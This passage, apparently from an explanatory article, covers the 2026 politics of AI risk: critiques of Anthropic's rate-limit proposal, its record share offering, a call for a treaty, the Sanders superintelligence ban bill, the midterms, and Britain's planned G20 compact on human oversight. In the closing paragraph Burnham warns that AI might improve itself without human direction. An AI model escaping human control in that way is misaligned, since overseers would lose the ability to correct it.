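Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A fixed ceiling on what AI systems may do would let rivals catch up with the leader, but an equal limit on everyone's rate of progress would keep it ahead. Amodei proposed limits on the rate and promised that companies could slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His proposal could make AI safer and still benefit Anthropic, and that benefit is a good reason for someone else to write the rules.

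Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest share offering on record, the Associated Press reported. The warnings did not scare off enough investors to prevent a record offering. It is impossible to tell from one sale whether the warnings attracted any investors, because investors also knew how fast the company was growing.

### Political effects

Within a day, on 9 September, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's estimate in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD. He called for a multinational treaty on AI and asked Burnham to put the subject on the agenda of the G7 and G20. The UN's human rights chief also called for guarantees on AI safety, according to Huamani (2026).

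The most drastic proposal in the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence, did not start with Coxon's post. Axios described the plan as already public on 9 September, so he had probably been preparing it before then. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the definition would cover systems already in use. Congress has not passed the bill. The warnings gave Sanders a larger audience, and he was still calling for a ban in early December.

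Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Voters had these worries before September. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well while the industry's did poorly, and considered strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. The results therefore show that the public was willing to restrain AI companies, but give little sign that fear of extinction was the reason.

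On 30 November Burnham called on all countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and reporting of dangerous incidents. The plan is close to what Jones had asked for, although the July attack and a parliamentary committee's call for legislation had also pressed the government to act. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, so for now the plan does not bind any company.
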